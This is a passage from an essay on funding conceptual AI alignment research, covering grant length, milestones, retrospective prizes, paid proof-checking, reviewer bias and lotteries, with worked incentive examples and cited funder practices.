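A longer grant may not reduce the pressure to produce countable output if the funder still counts output at the end. In the earlier example of a twelve-month grant, a researcher who valued renewal at 72 spent nine months a year on output, and the research was worth 27 instead of 36. Suppose the grant lasts three years and renewal is therefore worth three times as much, 216. If the funder counts output from all three years, each month of output adds only a third as much to the chance of renewal. The two changes cancel out, so the researcher still spends nine months a year on output. The research is worth 81 over three years, the same as with three one-year grants.

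If the funder looks only at the final year, the researcher can do good work for two years, worth 36 each, but will spend the whole third year on output, so the total is only 72. To do better, the funder has to judge renewal differently or reduce what the researcher loses if the grant isn't renewed, as the Howard Hughes wind-down period does. If the wind-down period reduced that loss from 216 to 72 at the end of a three-year grant, and the funder counted output from all three years, the researcher would spend seven months a year on output and the research would be worth 35 a year.

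Current alignment funders mostly offer shorter terms. Open Philanthropy expected single projects to last six months to two years, and Schmidt Sciences offered one to three years in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The UK AI Security Institute normally paid grantees monthly in arrears, provided they reported against milestones. Milestones protect public money, but a theorist may choose ones that are easy to reach, such as proving another lemma. A milestone could instead require the theorist to decide whether to keep a definition and to give reasons, so that abandoning a bad one would count as progress.

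Applicants can game grants that fund people rather than projects by building a reputation first and relaxing after the award. These grants are meant to free researchers from the need to produce impressive theorems, but a researcher might spend several years producing them to win one. Parr and colleagues also warn that choosing people by the usual signs of achievement may reinforce existing advantages.

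### Prizes for finished work

Gross and Bergstrom suggest rewarding completed research as another way to avoid wasting effort on proposals. A prize for older work would also let judges see whether anyone had used a theorem, found an error in it or tested its assumptions. If judges had awarded a prize when Wentworth and Lorell announced their natural latents proof, they would have rewarded a false lemma, but three months later they would have known about the counterexample.

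The delay makes such prizes unsuitable as a newcomer's only income. A one-in-five chance of $100,000 in five years is worth $20,000 on average, but the researcher can't use it to pay this year's rent. Prizes therefore work better as an addition to grants, giving researchers some reason to care whether their work will still look good later.

Gross and Bergstrom list several dangers, including extra advantages for people who are already successful and new barriers for groups that have long had less access to research careers. People could also game the judges' measure of past success, for example by persuading friends to cite their theorems. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether retrospective prizes improve conceptual alignment research. These prizes would require judges to decide which problems had mattered, unlike the contest on eliciting latent knowledge.

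### Paying people to check and explain

A funder could pay people to check the theorems in work it has funded. At $100 an hour, a week of checking would cost $4,000, or about 9 per cent of an average Long-Term Future Fund grant. Checking a random quarter of such grants would cost about 2 per cent of the total amount granted. Every author would then have some reason to be careful, if the checkers were good enough to find mistakes.

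Since proof assistants can check many of the steps, the paid reader should concentrate on definitions, linking assumptions and the claims others make about the result. Chan, Lang and Jenner covered all three in their review of Wentworth's work, and made it much easier for outsiders to see what was missing.

The funder could also commission a two-page, plain-language explanation from someone other than the author. Such an explanation could have helped Habryka evaluate Kosoy's dense mathematical work. The author should be able to correct mistakes in it, but not remove an accurate account of what the theorems leave open.

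Evidence on paid checking is scarce. Parr and colleagues mention the National Institutes of Health's Replication Prize, which rewards rigorous attempts to confirm earlier results, but give no measure of its effect. Paying checkers by the hour seems safer than paying them for each error, which would encourage them to report trivial ones. Checkers may be too kind if they hope for work from the authors, or too harsh if they are rivals. Publishing their reports with the authors' replies would help readers notice either bias.

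### Acquaintances and confident talkers

Legible output, such as a theorem, can help an applicant who knows nobody. If funders instead rely on interviews, references and judgements of character, they may favour friends and people who speak confidently. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund recommended early grants to a friend and a housemate, so this is a real possibility. Grants to people could make the problem worse, because one mistaken judgement then lasts for years.

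Funders can reduce this danger without making applicants compete on theorems again. Reviewers can score the written claim and its assumptions before they learn the applicant's name, as they do in the Austrian programme's first screening. Reviewers in the Volkswagen Foundation's lottery scheme also assessed anonymous draft proposals. In a field as small as conceptual alignment, some reviewers will recognise the author anyway. Interviewers can also ask every applicant the same main questions, and a manager who knows an applicant can leave the decision to somebody else.

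Of these practices, only lotteries prevent charm from influencing which qualified proposals are funded. After the German programme replaced a first-come, first-served system with a lottery, the proportion of women among its winners rose from 38 to about 47 per cent. More women also applied, but Luebber and colleagues compared different years, so something else may have contributed.

A correct and relevant theorem should be enough to show that an unknown applicant can do technical work, and to get them an interview. Funders can also accept other evidence of ability, such as a careful criticism of someone else's result, and give no extra credit for a proof that is harder than it needs to be.

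### What a small fund can afford

A small fund can start using the statement of assumptions, separate scores and short calls immediately, because they require little beyond the evaluators' time. It can also pay for an occasional check. Drawing lots among the last few indistinguishable proposals costs no money, though reviewers still have to agree that the proposals are sound. Longer grants are harder to afford. The Transformative AI Fund began with about $0.9 million, so a single three-year grant at $100,000 a year would have used a third of that. A small fund could offer two-year grants to a few proven researchers, or promise every grantee a few months' notice before support ends.

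Retrospective prizes need a funder that applicants expect to still exist in five or ten years, and a large programme of long grants needs enough money to survive some expensive failures.

Large funders can also run experiments to find out what works. New Zealand's Health Research Council has chosen among shortlisted applicants at random since 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used this lottery to compare winners and losers as in a medical trial, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. With applicants' consent, an alignment funder could use its own proposals and reviewers to test whether adding an irrelevant theorem to a proposal raises its score. If scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 20, the funder would need about 500 reviews, half of them of proposals with the theorem, to have an 80 per cent chance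 of detecting a five-point effect. A fund with 90 applications a month, as the Long-Term Future Fund had in early 2023, could collect that many in about six months with one such review per application.
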